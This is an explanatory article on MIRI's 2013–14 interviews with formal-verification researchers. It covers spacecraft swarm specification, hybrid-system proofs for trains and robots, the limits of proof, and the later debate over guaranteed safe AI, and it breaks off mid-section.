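# MIRI's 2013–14 interviews on formal verification: NASA spacecraft, hybrid systems and high-assurance AI

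## Why MIRI interviewed verification researchers

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a computer system meets a precise statement of what it must do. Engineers apply it mostly where a mistake is expensive or deadly, as in processors, railway signalling, flight control and spacecraft. In 2013 and 2014, Luke Muehlhauser interviewed people who do this work. He was then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that studies how to keep very capable AI safe. He held the post until mid-2015, when he announced in *June 2015 Newsletter* (Muehlhauser, 2015) that he was moving to the charity evaluator GiveWell, and Nate Soares took over.

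*A conversation about MIRI strategy*, Open Philanthropy's transcript of an October 2013 meeting, records MIRI's reasons for caring about verification. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a MIRI research fellow, thought that civilization was not handling "AI friendliness" (MIRI's term for advanced AI reliably acting for the good of people) on its own, so MIRI would have to. Muehlhauser described a change of mind at the start of 2013, from strategy research to technical research, partly because no one else seemed likely to make the technical progress. He also compared MIRI's problem with autopilot software, whose developers want guarantees about its behaviour and so choose a different architecture from the one they would choose if they only wanted it to work with little design effort. The easiest route to artificial general intelligence (AGI, a machine that can reason about as wide a range of things as a person)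 was probably "some massive kluge" of machine learning and narrow algorithms, but Muehlhauser did not think anyone who began with safety would build that.

Two of the visitors had doubts. Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student at Stanford, thought that the more technical work researchers do on safety, the later in development they can add it. Dario Amodei, later the chief executive of Anthropic, asked why a vision module trained by opaque statistical methods should make a whole AI dangerous. When Muehlhauser brought up the care that goes into sending a robot to Mars, Steinhardt answered that a Mars rover works in an extremely restricted environment and that the methods used for it do not carry over well to messier places. Muehlhauser agreed that a superintelligence would need far more work than a rover. People who verify aircraft, trains and space probes could speak to this disagreement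 from experience.

The interview series covered much more than verification. Muehlhauser (2014), in *Research Updates*, listed nine new "expert interviews" in a single March newsletter, including one on space colonization and one on computational social choice. The verification interviews cluster between January and May 2014. The blog archive of MIRI (2014) lists the interview with Kathleen Fisher, who managed a programme on high-assurance vehicles at DARPA, the US military's research agency, under 10 January. MIRI's *Emil Vassev on Formal Verification* (2014) is dated 30 January. The interview with Gerwin Klein, which MIRI (2014) filed under 11 February, is consistent with that date, since Muehlhauser repeated in it a question he had "previously asked Emil Vassev". MIRI then published *André Platzer on Verifying Cyber-Physical Systems* (2014) on 15 February, *Armando Tacchella on Safety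 in Future AI Systems* (2014) on 2 March, *Suresh Jagannathan on higher-order program verification* (2014) on 30 April, *Michael Fisher on verifying autonomous systems* (2014) on 9 May, *Benjamin Pierce on clean-slate security architectures* (2014) on 11 May and *Johann Schumann on high-assurance systems* (2014) on 24 May. Not all of these interviews touched on AI; the one with Jagannathan was entirely about programming languages.

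In MIRI's interview with Tacchella, an engineer at the University of Genoa, Muehlhauser distinguished two approaches to long-term AI safety. "Bottom up" approaches extend the methods that already give confident guarantees about today's limited systems. "Top down" approaches start with guesses about the capabilities AI might have decades later and use them to guide research now. His top-down examples, such as how a self-modifying AI could reason coherently about changes to its own decision-making code, were close to MIRI's own agenda. The verification researchers mostly worked from the bottom up, and Muehlhauser supposed that most people working on AI safety did too.

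### The basic terms, with a lift as the example

Take a lift that serves three floors. Its door must never open between them. A formal specification is a statement, in a language with exact mathematical meaning, of what a system must or must not do, and one line of the lift's specification could be

□ (open → level)

The box means "at every moment" and the arrow means "implies", so the line requires that whenever the door is open, the car is level with a floor. This is a safety property, which requires that something bad never happens. A lift whose door never opens would satisfy it, so a specification also needs liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens. In this example, the lift must eventually answer every call.

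Formal verification means proving mathematically that the system, or a model of it, meets the specification. Validation means checking that the specification and the model of the world are the right ones. In MIRI's interview, Platzer summarizes the two as "did I build the system right?" and "did I build the right system?" A verified lift can still hurt someone. The line above does not rule out the door closing on a passenger's arm, and if the sensor that reports "level" has worn out, the model used in the proof no longer matches the lift.

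One of the two main ways to get the proof is model checking, an automatic search through every state that a finite model of the system can reach. If the lift's car has five positions (three floors and two gaps between them), the door two and the motor three (up, down, off), there are 5 × 2 × 3 = 30 conceivable states. The model checker starts from the initial state, follows every step that the controller allows, and looks for a state where the door is open while the car is between floors. If it finds one, it prints the steps that led there. Two such lifts have 900 combined states, three have 27,000, and *n* have 30 to the power *n*. This exponential growth in states as components are added is called the state explosion, and it limits the size of system that model checking can handle.

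Theorem proving derives the property from axioms by logical steps that a computer checks, with or without human guidance. For the lift, the proof is an induction. A state is defined as good if the door is closed, or if the door is open while the car is level with a floor and the motor is off. The lift starts in a good state. The controller opens the door only when the car is level and the motor is off, and it starts the motor only when the door is closed, so no step leads from a good state to a bad one. The proof works for any number of floors. However, it often takes a person to find the right definition of "good".

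A high-assurance system is one for which there is strong, checkable evidence that it is safe, secure and correct. Proof can supply part of that evidence, but only for requirements that someone has written down. In *How Does Formal Verification Affect Software Testing?*, the computer scientist John Regehr discusses two such specifications, a ban on one common programming error and Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human being. He writes that "we know extremely little" about verifying anything like Asimov's law.

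### Two posts from 2013

MIRI's *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, which Muehlhauser wrote in August 2013, gave background to the interviews by summarizing what he called one common view. On this view, testing a system from outside, as a black box, gives some confidence in it, and people who can also inspect how it works can use further methods, including proof. But many of the most useful AI methods are among the hardest to inspect. A neural network stores what it has learned as numerical weights, and an engineer who reads them learns little about why it produced a given result. In a logic-based AI, by contrast, programmers write the knowledge as statements with exact meanings, which others can check for contradictions and sometimes reason about formally.

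Researchers had by then formally verified at least parts of flight controllers, rail controllers, pacemakers, compilers and operating-system kernels, but he acknowledged the limits of formal methods. He quoted John Fox, who had warned in 1993 that a formal guarantee is only as good as the specifier's ability to foresee hazards, and that every real system is to some degree open to unforeseen events. He also quoted Bowen and Hinchey on a project often cited as a major success of formal methods, in which developers had applied them to only about a tenth of the system.

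The post ended with three open questions. The first was whether logic keeps its advantage as systems grow. A logical system of 200 rules may be clearer than a 200-node Bayesian network (a diagram of variables joined by probabilities), but with 100,000 of each the answer is less obvious, since one can at least query the network about what it "believes". The second was whether labels such as "logic-based" predict transparency at all, given that either formalism can express the same model of the world. The third was how much of transparency comes from the system and how much from the interface people use to inspect it. Muehlhauser invited debate on these points when he announced the post on a forum under the title *Transparency in safety-critical systems*. One commenter replied that readable code misleads reviewers, because names and comments suggest what a passage is for and reviewers then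 stop testing it. Another asked how sure Muehlhauser was that a transparent program could be powerful enough to be a Friendly AI. That question is still relevant, since the strongest AI systems of 2026 are large neural networks, which the 2013 discussion placed among the opaque systems.

Tacchella had worked on an exception to the common view. He and Luca Pulina proved bounds on the output of a small trained neural network with a single hidden layer. Because of the exact functions inside such a network, no procedure is guaranteed to settle every question about it. They therefore replaced the network with a coarser one that maps ranges of inputs to ranges of outputs that always contain the true values. If the coarse version stays within the safe limits, so does the real network. Otherwise, they try the offending inputs on the real network to see whether the fault is real or the approximation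 was too rough. If it was too rough, they refine it and start again. The process may never finish, though Tacchella said in MIRI's interview that a reasonable number of refinements was often enough. The resulting proof guarantees what the network does without explaining what any neuron is for.

MIRI published *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* in October 2013. It argues that no system is provably safe in the strongest sense, because nobody can be certain that the formal requirements capture everything that matters or that the proof is free of error. Its supporting cases come from cryptography.

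Michael Rabin's 1979 encryption scheme shows how a system can meet the requirements it was proved to meet and still be insecure. The public key is a number *n*, the product of two secret primes. To encrypt a message, the sender squares it and keeps the remainder after division by *n*. To decrypt it, one finds a square root of that remainder, which is easy for someone who knows the primes. Rabin proved that anyone able to do this without the primes could also factor *n*. Cryptographers called schemes of this sort "provably secure", although they had only assumed that factoring is hard. Ron Rivest soon found a further gap, which is that an attacker can learn the primes by tricking the key's owner into decrypting a text the attacker has chosen. With *n* = 77, the attacker picks 10, squares it to get 100, and submits the remainder, 23. But 23 has four square roots here (10, 32, 45 and 67), and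 the owner may well send back 45. The difference between 45 and 10 is 35, which shares the factor 7 with 77, so the attacker now has the secret primes. Rabin's theorem was still correct, and the attack uses the same arithmetic as its proof, with the owner doing the hard step. MIRI added related attacks that security proofs usually leave out, such as reading secrets from error messages or from a computer's power consumption.

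The proof itself can also be wrong. In 2007, Boldyreva and colleagues published OMS, a kind of digital signature, and claimed to have proven it secure. According to MIRI, Hwang and colleagues showed two years later that the protocol was easy to break because its four-page proof contained an error no one had noticed. In MIRI's interview with Vassev, Muehlhauser called an error in the proof the less likely problem. A computer that checks each step of a proof removes most of the risk of such an error, but it can't detect that the requirements left something out.

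MIRI applied both reasons to Friendly AI, and expected the requirements to be much harder to state there than in computer security, because defining "friendly" takes a good deal of philosophy. It concluded with the slogan that a Friendly AI with a proof might work, and one without a proof "definitely won't work". The post supports the first half of the slogan but not the second, since showing that proofs raise confidence doesn't show that everything unproved fails. A footnote gives a better argument for the second half, quoting a 2005 remark by Yudkowsky about AI systems that rewrite themselves. If the underlying logic is consistent, a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as a proof of ten, whereas the risks of tested changes add up. If each of 10,000 rewrites has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of a fatal flaw, the chance that all of them are sound is about 1 in 22,000. So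 the slogan is strongest for an AI that modifies itself many times, and is mostly assertion for other systems.

MIRI also did not expect to prove everything. According to another footnote, early AGIs might be built in layers, an idea taken from Michael Fisher and colleagues, with only the "top" control layer open to proofs of correctness.

### The questions Muehlhauser repeated

Several questions from the strategy meeting and the two posts came back in one interview after another.

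- Do designers have to build safety in from the start? Muehlhauser told Vassev that he saw two "cultures" among AI scientists. One builds a working system by ordinary methods and tries to make it safe near the end, and most of the machine learning people he spoke to belonged to it. The other holds that strong guarantees are generally possible only for systems designed "from the ground up" with safety in mind. He asked Klein whether anyone was likely to verify an operating-system kernel that its authors had not designed for the purpose. In MIRI's interview with Pierce he asked whether developers could instead optimize for performance and patch the system afterwards, and what Pierce's colleagues would say.

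- How much confidence does proof add? For Vassev he imagined a space probe with a 70% chance of success after testing alone and 90% after testing and verification. As he noted himself, the verified probe would also have a different design, so the figures would not isolate the effect of the proof. He asked Pierce for rough betting odds. In MIRI's interview with Schumann he asked how much "safer" formal methods make a system, and whether anyone had measured it.

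- Can a proof carry probabilities? He did not mean the ordinary doubt about whether a specification is right. He meant a verifier that runs out of computing time and reports 80% confidence that the system has a property, much as a mathematician may be 80% sure of an unproved conjecture. He put this to Vassev and then, with that example, to Klein, as MIRI records. It would first need a theory of consistent degrees of belief in logical statements, which was close to a problem that MIRI's own workshops were working on.

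- Do autonomous machines outgrow control theory, the mathematics of steering a system by feedback from measurements? Muehlhauser read the same passage from a 1999 paper by Levitt, who thought they would, to Platzer, Klein and Tacchella. Each time he went on to ask which methods would matter most for assuring the safety of highly autonomous systems.

- Does transparency survive scale? Klein and Michael Fisher both got this one, straight from the August post. In MIRI's interview with Fisher, Muehlhauser added a possible way out: engineers might keep the part that makes the high-level decisions small enough to verify, while the layers beneath it grow as complex as they like.

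## Emil Vassev: specifying spacecraft that manage themselves

When Muehlhauser interviewed him, Emil Vassev was a research fellow at Lero, the Irish software engineering research centre. Much of his published work dealt with the Autonomous Nano-Technology Swarm (ANTS), a fleet of spacecraft that NASA had designed only on paper. *Swarm Technology at NASA*, by Vassev, Sterritt and colleagues, describes the concept. One version would send about a thousand tiny craft to the asteroid belt on solar sails. According to *PAM*, NASA's page on that version, they would be divided into ten subswarms of about a hundred craft, which would choose their asteroids as they came across them. In each team, workers would each carry one scientific instrument, a "ruler" would lead, and messengers would relay signals between craft that could not reach each other directly.

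People on Earth could not steer a thousand craft at that distance, so the swarm would have to manage itself. It would reorganize its teams (self-configuration), improve with experience (self-optimization), recover from damage (self-healing) and guard against dangers such as solar storms (self-protection). In MIRI's interview, Vassev calls these goals self-* objectives, where the asterisk stands for whatever follows "self". In one of the more drastic strategies, a worker with a broken instrument might shield its replacement by taking the impact of an oncoming asteroid.

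### One policy, from event to action

Vassev wrote these objectives in a language of his own, the Autonomic System Specification Language (ASSL). An ASSL policy has three main parts. An event happens at a moment, as when a timer goes off. It starts or ends a "fluent", a condition that lasts for a while. The policy then links each fluent to an action. Vassev and Hinchey (2009), in *ASSL Specification and Code Generation of Self-Healing Behavior for NASA Swarm-Based Systems*, give a policy for detecting the loss of a worker:

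1. Every 60 seconds, a timer event in the worker starts a fluent called "in heartbeat notification". Its action sends a short "heartbeat" message to the ruler, and the fluent ends.
2. Every 90 seconds, a timer event in the ruler starts a matching fluent there, and its action looks for the heartbeat.
3. If the heartbeat has arrived, the ruler checks whether the worker has also reported a broken instrument. If so, the ruler reorganizes the team.
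4. If no heartbeat has arrived, the failed action triggers the event "spacecraft lost". This starts a fluent for the whole swarm, whose action is to notify Earth.

The ASSL tools turned 293 lines of specification into 8,159 lines of Java, and Vassev and Hinchey ran three versions. In the first, nothing went wrong and the heartbeats arrived. In the second, a simulated collision after 75 seconds broke the worker's instrument. The ruler's next check still reported the instrument as sound because it relied on a heartbeat sent before the collision. When the damage report arrived, the ruler called for a new team. In the third, a collision after 45 seconds stopped the worker from sending its first heartbeat, and the swarm notified Earth.

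These runs show the right actions starting in the right order. They show less about healing, because the generated code was a skeleton with some empty methods. The specification leaves the action that reorganizes the team empty, so the second run presumably reported success without reorganizing anything.

None of this flew. NASA tentatively scheduled the asteroid mission for 2020–2025 but never built it, and no longer maintains the page. *Developing Experimental Models for NASA Missions with ASSL* (Vassev and Hinchey, 2010) also discusses a model of how the Voyager probes process images, but Voyager launched in 1977 and the ASSL model ran only in simulation. Spacecraft swarms have since flown on a small scale. NASA's *What is Starling* describes four small satellites, launched in July 2023, that have planned manoeuvres and shared out observations without direct control from the ground. They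 fly in low Earth orbit, and NASA presents the mission as a test of whether the technologies work as expected.

Muehlhauser opened the interview with a passage from *Swarm Technology at NASA* stating that software developed with formal methods "tends to be more reliable". Vassev and colleagues later concede that current verification methods cannot handle ANTS because it has too many states. ASSL's own checker searched specifications for inconsistencies such as ambiguous definitions, but Vassev and Hinchey acknowledged in 2010 that it could not establish safety or liveness properties. *Automated test case generation of self-managing policies for NASA prototype missions* (Vassev, Hinchey and Nixon, 2010) reported that ASSL specifications sometimes contained logical faults. So the NASA work was mostly formal specification, and the evidence that the policies behaved well came from running the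 generated code.

The heartbeat policy shows how a logical fault could get past such a checker without making the text of the specification inconsistent. The worker sends three heartbeats in the time the ruler makes two checks. Suppose the radio channel stored unread messages and the ruler read one at each check. After an hour, 20 unread heartbeats would be waiting, and a worker that died then would look healthy for another half hour.

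### From hazards to requirements

Muehlhauser described two cultures, and Vassev leaned towards the one that designs for safety from the start. He reasoned that an AI can respond to a hazard only through functions the system already has. For example, an AI that controls a craft with no heartbeat signal cannot discover that a distant worker has failed, however clever it is.

He described four steps for getting from hazards to requirements. Engineers first list the hazards, the conditions that may lead to an accident. They then trace how the system could get from a safe state to the accident. Next they identify the capabilities the system needs to do its job and stay safe. Finally, they derive requirements that prevent the hazard or limit the damage, often as self-* objectives. In ANTS, one hazard is a team that relies on a dead worker, and its causes include collisions. The capability needed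 is the heartbeat, and the requirement is the policy above. The whole method depends on the first step because, as MIRI had pointed out, a proof doesn't cover hazards that nobody listed.

This is also why Vassev saw proof as a complement to testing. Engineers can make mistakes both when they write the requirements and when they implement them. He said formal methods reveal flaws before anyone writes the program, improve the requirements, and help produce better tests. People had been testing ASSL policies by feeding in events by hand, and Vassev and colleagues began work on a tool that would generate the tests from the specification.

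When Muehlhauser asked how much confidence proof adds, Vassev's intuition was that the three benefits together might give "up to 99% safety guarantee". He cited no data for the figure and did not define what it measures. A 99% chance that a probe completes its mission would be excellent, but if a self-driving car had a 99% chance of completing each trip without injuring anyone, a commuter who made two trips a day would injure someone about every 50 days. Vassev also gave no figure for a system that engineers had only tested, so his estimate doesn't show how much difference verification makes. It supports little more than the view that formal methods help a good deal but never remove all risk.

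### What formal methods could not express

Vassev thought that engineers can formalize basically any property they can measure, quantify or describe as a function. But he said that liveness properties are hard to formalize because they involve uncertainty, and that goals a system can partly satisfy are difficult and often impossible to formalize. He thought human behaviour and principles tied to ethics, feelings and cultural differences could not be formalized, because nobody could express something like emotional bias as a meaningful state of a system.

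The claim about liveness is wrong if it concerns what one can write down. Temporal logic, the notation used for the lift, states liveness properties in a line. If a diamond means "now or at some later moment", the requirement that the swarm reports every lost craft is

□ (lost → ◇ reported)

Vassev had worked with such formulas. *Model checking for autonomic systems specified with ASSL* (2009), which he wrote with Mike Hinchey and Aaron Quigley, includes a case study that checks liveness properties.

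No test can refute the formula, because however long the tester waits, the report may still come. A proof usually needs an assumption about the environment, for example that a broken radio link eventually works again. The formula is also weak, since a report that arrives a century late satisfies it. Engineers often replace "eventually" with a deadline, such as three minutes. This turns the requirement into a safety property, which a single late report would refute.

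Partly satisfied goals are a mixed case. "Survey at least 80% of the asteroids within range" is easy to formalize once someone has chosen the 80%, but an engineer can't use formal methods to decide whether 80% is the right number or what the swarm should sacrifice to reach it. Vassev's point about ethics is stronger, because people disagree about what is right, and even where they agree, no sensor can measure it.

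### Deductive and probabilistic guarantees

A deductive guarantee is a complete proof that a property holds, given the axioms and the model. Vassev said that these guarantees are possible only for simple safety properties, because the proof often does not terminate. He was referring to first-order logic, a standard language for mathematical statements. A program that searches systematically for a proof in this logic will eventually find one if the statement follows from the axioms, but may search forever if it does not.

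That limits fully automatic search, but a person can still find the key steps and leave the computer to check them. Gerwin Klein's team had already used this approach to prove that an entire operating-system kernel, seL4, meets its specification, which is much more than proving a simple safety property.

Vassev gave the example of writing down all of a car's rules, such as a limit of 20 mph near schools, and said that a complete proof might fail because other premises could refute the conclusion. In classical logic, however, extra premises never undo a proof. Contradictory premises are dangerous because every statement follows from them, including "the car is safe". Engineers therefore need to check that the rules are consistent before they trust anything proved from them.

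Vassev said that a probabilistic guarantee brings less confidence than a deductive one but can cover more complex properties. Suppose 1% of heartbeats get lost at random, and the ruler reports a craft lost only after three missing heartbeats in a row. The chance that any given three heartbeats from a healthy worker all go missing is then one in a million. This calculation is itself deductive, but the 1% figure and the assumption that losses are independent are uncertain. A solar storm that blocked the radio for ten minutes would violate that assumption.

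Muehlhauser had instead asked about degrees of confidence in an unfinished proof. Vassev replied with Bayesian methods, which start from a prior belief about a quantity and update it on evidence, but he did not say how to apply them to an unfinished proof. He suggested using both kinds of guarantee on different properties of one system and combining the results under conditions that must hold for the whole system.

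### State explosion and the cost of abstraction

Model checking avoids the search for a proof, but it has to visit every reachable state. Vassev, Hinchey and Quigley explain in *Towards Model Checking with Java PathFinder for Autonomic Systems* that each state of an ASSL system combines the states of all the processes running in it. Ten craft with ten states each have 10¹⁰, or ten billion, joint states. A checker that examined a million states a second would finish in just under three hours. Twenty such craft have 10²⁰ joint states, which would take about three million years, and the full swarm of a thousand has 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

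Real programs reach the limit sooner, because each craft has far more than ten states. At the time, Java PathFinder, a NASA tool that model-checks Java programs directly, could effectively handle about 10,000 lines of code. The heartbeat skeleton, with one ruler, one worker and several empty methods, already had 8,159 lines, including comments.

Vassev called abstraction the most efficient solution. An abstract model merges states that differ only in details. If it records only whether each of the ten craft is working or lost, the ten billion joint states shrink to 1,024. But "lost" then covers both a craft destroyed by an asteroid and an intact craft with a dead radio. The intact craft could drift into the worker sent to replace it, and the abstract model cannot represent that danger.

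The direction in which an abstraction errs also matters. Checking Tacchella's coarse neural network could produce false alarms but could not miss a violation. For ASSL, Vassev and colleagues considered an abstraction that explores only the execution paths that seem important. They acknowledged that this could miss fatal errors, such as a deadlock, in which processes wait for one another forever.

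Vassev also recommended a neglected method from control engineering that replaces each component with a simpler, linear model of its behaviour near its normal operating point. These models have few states and are easy to analyse, but they are least reliable in an emergency, when the system has moved far from that point.

### The car and the pedestrian

Muehlhauser asked Vassev to apply this to a self-driving car. He assumed nobody could formalize "never be in a state such that the car has injured a pedestrian", and asked which other requirements one could prove to raise confidence while still letting the car drive normally.

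Vassev's answer was to identify all the critical situations in which the car is close to pedestrians, describe each as a state of the car and its surroundings, and attach a self-* objective to it. Near a school, the car slows to 20 mph. In snow, ice or poor visibility, it drives slowly with its lights and wipers on. If the brakes malfunction as the car approaches pedestrians, the car turns off its engine.

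One can write the last rule as

□ (brakes failed ∧ pedestrian near → engine off)

where ∧ means "and". A verifier could probably prove that the car's software obeys it, yet the rule may be dangerous. Turning off the engine does not stop a car. With the drive disengaged, a car without brakes that is moving at 20 mph on a level road can roll for more than 200 metres, and on a slope it may speed up. In many cars, turning off the engine also removes the power assistance from the steering, which the car may need to avoid the pedestrian. In an electric car the motor can slow the wheels, so switching it off may take away the best remaining brake. The proof would be correct and the pedestrian might still be hit.

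A better rule would address where the car ends up. It might require the car always to keep enough distance to stop by some means that still works. To prove that the car follows this rule, engineers need a model of its motion as well as a model of its program. They also need "pedestrian near" to be true whenever a pedestrian is near, which in a self-driving car depends on cameras and a trained vision system. Vassev accepted that 100% safety is impossible in an open world, where designers cannot list every critical situation in advance.

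### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

A more ambitious proposal faced the same problem in 2024, when David Dalrymple, Steve Omohundro, Yoshua Bengio and others described an approach they called "guaranteed safe AI". It combines a mathematical model of the world, a formal specification of which outcomes in that model are acceptable, and a verifier. The verifier must produce a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification in the model or that its chance of failing stays below a set limit.

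Critics objected that nobody can build the model of the world that such proofs need. One proposal was a DNA synthesizer with a proof that it will not produce anything harmful. The critics argued that proving this for a new virus would require simulating its effects on a human body over years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes of one unusually simple cell's life, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even a perfect model would need detailed data about the body, and the synthesizer's owner would still have to confirm that the machine matches the one in the proof. Verification in space had the same limit. Engineers used formal verification on the computer system that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but their proof did not cover the descent itself or a defective transistor.

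Defenders answered that the critics were attacking a much broader claim than the proposals make. The defenders' examples include a synthesizer that cannot make certain listed pathogens, a computer that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, and AI chips that stop working outside a permitted area. None of these requires a simulation of a human body. A world model can also be crude, provided that it errs on the safe side, as Tacchella's coarse network did, but the verifier will then reject many harmless actions.

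The disagreement is therefore largely about how well narrow requirements can stand in for "causes no harm". A verifier can check each narrow requirement, but the requirement's value depends on how much harm it excludes. A list of known pathogens excludes those pathogens but not a new one, and Vassev's brake rule fails even in the situation it was written for. The critics have the better case on general guarantees against harm in an open world, since no one has shown how to specify such harm, while the defenders have the better case on restricted devices.

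Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funding body, took up the idea in its Safeguarded AI programme, directed by Dalrymple. In June 2025 it was looking for a single team to lead the second phase of the programme's machine-learning part, for which DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025), a grant listing, gives a budget of £18 million. In November ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part and decided to broaden the programme's mathematical tools instead of paying for specialized AI systems that could use them. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) attributes the decision to the speed of progress in frontier AI. ARIA said it still believed in the overall vision.

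The programme continues in 2026 in this narrower form, concentrating on the toolkit and on cybersecurity, with Dalrymple now its technical adviser, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. The revised plan, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis*, describes fleets of AI agents that would produce formally verified products very quickly. It still lists how to write safety specifications for more types of system among its open questions. Cybersecurity is a good place to start because the thing to be verified is often a program, which already has an exact meaning, whereas for the car, engineers would first have to describe the road and the people on it.

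## André Platzer: proving that moving machines stay safe

Vassev's brake rule failed because it described the car's program but left out the car's motion. André Platzer, then an assistant professor of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, works on proofs that cover both. He studies hybrid systems, in which discrete steps, such as a program's decisions, interact with continuous change, such as motion. A train's computer decides every so often whether to brake, and the train keeps moving between decisions. In MIRI's interview, Platzer explained that engineers can't understand the two parts separately, because a command's effect depends on the physics, which in turn depends on the commands.

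### A logic that includes motion

Platzer began designing differential dynamic logic, a logic for stating and proving properties of hybrid systems, at the start of his PhD. It adds differential equations, which give the rate at which quantities change, to an older logic for ordinary programs. A model in this logic reads like a short program:

- x := e gives x the value e, and x := * gives it any value at all.
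- ?Q lets the run continue only if Q is true.
- x′ = f(x) & Q lets x change continuously, for any length of time, as long as Q stays true.
- α; β runs α and then β, α ∪ β runs either one, and α* repeats α any number of times.

If α is such a program, [α] P means that P is true after every possible run of α, and ⟨α⟩ P means that P is true after at least one. A typical safety theorem has the form

start → [(controller; physics)*] safe

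In words, if the starting condition holds, the system is safe after every run of the controller and the physics. A run may end after any number of rounds and at any instant of the motion, so the theorem covers every moment of the system's operation.

Checking the states one by one is impossible here because a train's position alone can have infinitely many values. Platzer's group therefore built KeYmaera, a theorem prover for the logic. It usually needs guidance from an expert.

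### When a train has to brake

Platzer had both theoretical and practical reasons for the work. Early on, someone showed him a model of the European Train Control System in which the designers had chosen critical numbers, such as the point where braking starts, more or less at random after running a few simulations. The braking point they chose caused a collision as soon as the speed rose a little.

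A simple controller shows how that can happen. Let z be the train's position, v its speed and m the point it must not pass. In the version that Platzer, in *Train Control Verification*, gives on his lecture slides, the controller compares the remaining distance with a braking point SB:

(?m − z ≤ SB; a := −b) ∪ (?m − z ≥ SB; a := A)

The controller brakes the train at rate b if the remaining distance is at most SB, and otherwise accelerates it at rate A. The train then moves for up to ε seconds before the controller checks again.

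The worst case is a train that is just outside the braking point when the controller looks. It accelerates for the full ε seconds, covers εv + Aε²/2, and reaches the speed v + Aε. It then needs (v + Aε)²/(2b) to stop. Adding the two distances gives the smallest safe value:

SB = v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv)

With b = 5 m/s², A = 2 m/s² and ε = 0.5 s (figures that suit a car better than a train), a vehicle needs 54.35 m at 20 m/s and 64.15 m at 22 m/s. A designer who tested only at 20 m/s might fix the braking point at 55 m, which is unsafe above about 20.1 m/s. At 22 m/s, a vehicle with slightly more than 55 m left accelerates once more, then brakes, and passes the stopping point at about 9.5 m/s.

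Even a test at 22 m/s could miss this. If the controller happens to check the distance at exactly 55 m, it brakes immediately and stops with 6.6 m to spare. The collision occurs only with an unlucky combination of speed and timing, which a few simulations may not produce.

The proof that the formula works is an induction, as it was for the lift. The property that stays true throughout is

v² ≤ 2b(m − z)

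which means that the train can still stop in time if it brakes now. While the train brakes, both sides shrink at the same rate, 2bv, so the inequality survives. The prover can check this from the rates alone, without solving the equations of motion. The controller allows acceleration only when there is room for one more cycle of it, so the inequality survives that too. And since v² is never negative, the train never passes m.

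The proof holds for all values of v, b, A and ε that satisfy its conditions, so engineers can change the train without redoing the proof. *European Train Control System* (2009), a case study with proofs in KeYmaera, adds that the parameters must also allow for disturbances such as wind and friction. But someone still has to supply b, and the theorem guarantees safety only if the vehicle can brake that hard. If wet rails cut the braking rate from 5 to 4 m/s², the vehicle that needed 54.35 m overshoots by about 11 m.

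### Levitt's argument and Platzer's reply

Trains run on rails towards a known stopping point, but general-purpose robots would work on roads and in homes. In the 1999 paper that Muehlhauser quoted to several interviewees, Levitt argued that the unexpected happens routinely in such places, and that halting at every surprise is impractical or even unsafe. Feedback control needs an advance model of what can happen, and nobody can provide one for an open environment. Levitt concluded that control theory would not be enough and that robots would need decision theory, which means putting values on possible outcomes and choosing actions accordingly.

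Platzer had some sympathy for the conclusion but rejected the argument. He replied that decision theory needs even more models, because it must also model the robot's prior beliefs, how perception updates them, and the downsides of each action. He also doubted that a robot could always work out the best action in time. A correct decision that comes half an hour late is useless, so he wanted safe responses that engineers had verified beforehand.

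This shows that decision theory still needs models, but it doesn't answer Levitt's premise that designers cannot foresee everything. Platzer partly answers that premise with a nondeterministic model, which can allow an obstacle to move in any way without specifying what the obstacle is or what goals it has.

His group used such a model for a ground robot. They first assumed that obstacles stand still. When they let obstacles move anywhere, the proof no longer worked until they also assumed a maximum speed. The postdocs who tried the verified controller were annoyed that it avoided narrow doorways, which nobody had programmed it to do. It avoided them because the model allowed for an obstacle racing out from behind the door frame, where the robot could not see it.

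Suppose, for example, that a robot brakes at 1 m/s² and people move at up to 2 m/s. At 1 m/s the robot takes one second and half a metre to stop, and a person can cover two metres in that second, so it needs 2.5 m of clear view. If it can see only 1 m past the door frame, it has to slow to about 0.45 m/s, even with no reaction time. (Someone may still walk into the robot after it has stopped, which no controller can prevent.)

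An unverified controller for a similar task collided with obstacles, at first because its designers had treated them all as static. After they corrected that, it still collided because it ignored obstacles hidden by corners. Platzer said his industrial partners confirmed that partly hidden obstacles caused trouble in practice, and that they did not find the verified controller too cautious for its intended use.

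Levitt had also claimed that a robot whose perceptions were certain would have almost no uncertainty in its behaviour. Platzer countered with the example of a robot for skull-base surgery. Its developers had followed best practice and scrutinized the controllers, but Yanni Kouskoulas of the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory used KeYmaera to find two subtle flaws that did not depend on faulty sensors. One was a timing error caused by the system's inertia, and the other arose when control actions worked against each other in particular geometrical arrangements.

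In *Certifying the Safe Design of a Virtual Fixture Control Algorithm*, Kouskoulas, Renshaw and colleagues proved that the original algorithm, which guides the surgeon's tool by pushing back on it, was unsafe in general. They then used the logic to help design a safe replacement. In *Formal Methods for Robotic System Control Software*, Kouskoulas, Platzer and Kazanzides (2013) proved that a simplified version with a single boundary behaves safely for all possible inputs. These proofs concern the tool's movement, and a surgeon or a scan may still put the boundary in the wrong place.

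Platzer's last example was ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for airliners that the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing. It already used decision theory. Its designers scored outcomes, and a computer found the advice with the best expected score. Preventing collisions was obviously the top priority, but the designers also had to choose secondary goals, such as avoiding needless manoeuvres, and model how pilots respond. Platzer said he had still seen an "optimal" interim version that nobody would want, even after years of skilled work.

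### Getting the model right

Platzer's main conclusion was that verification reduces whether such a system is correct to whether its model is right. That is a large reduction, since the surgical robot's flaws would have remained even with a perfect model of the world. But the model still has to be validated, and he offered two remedies for that problem.

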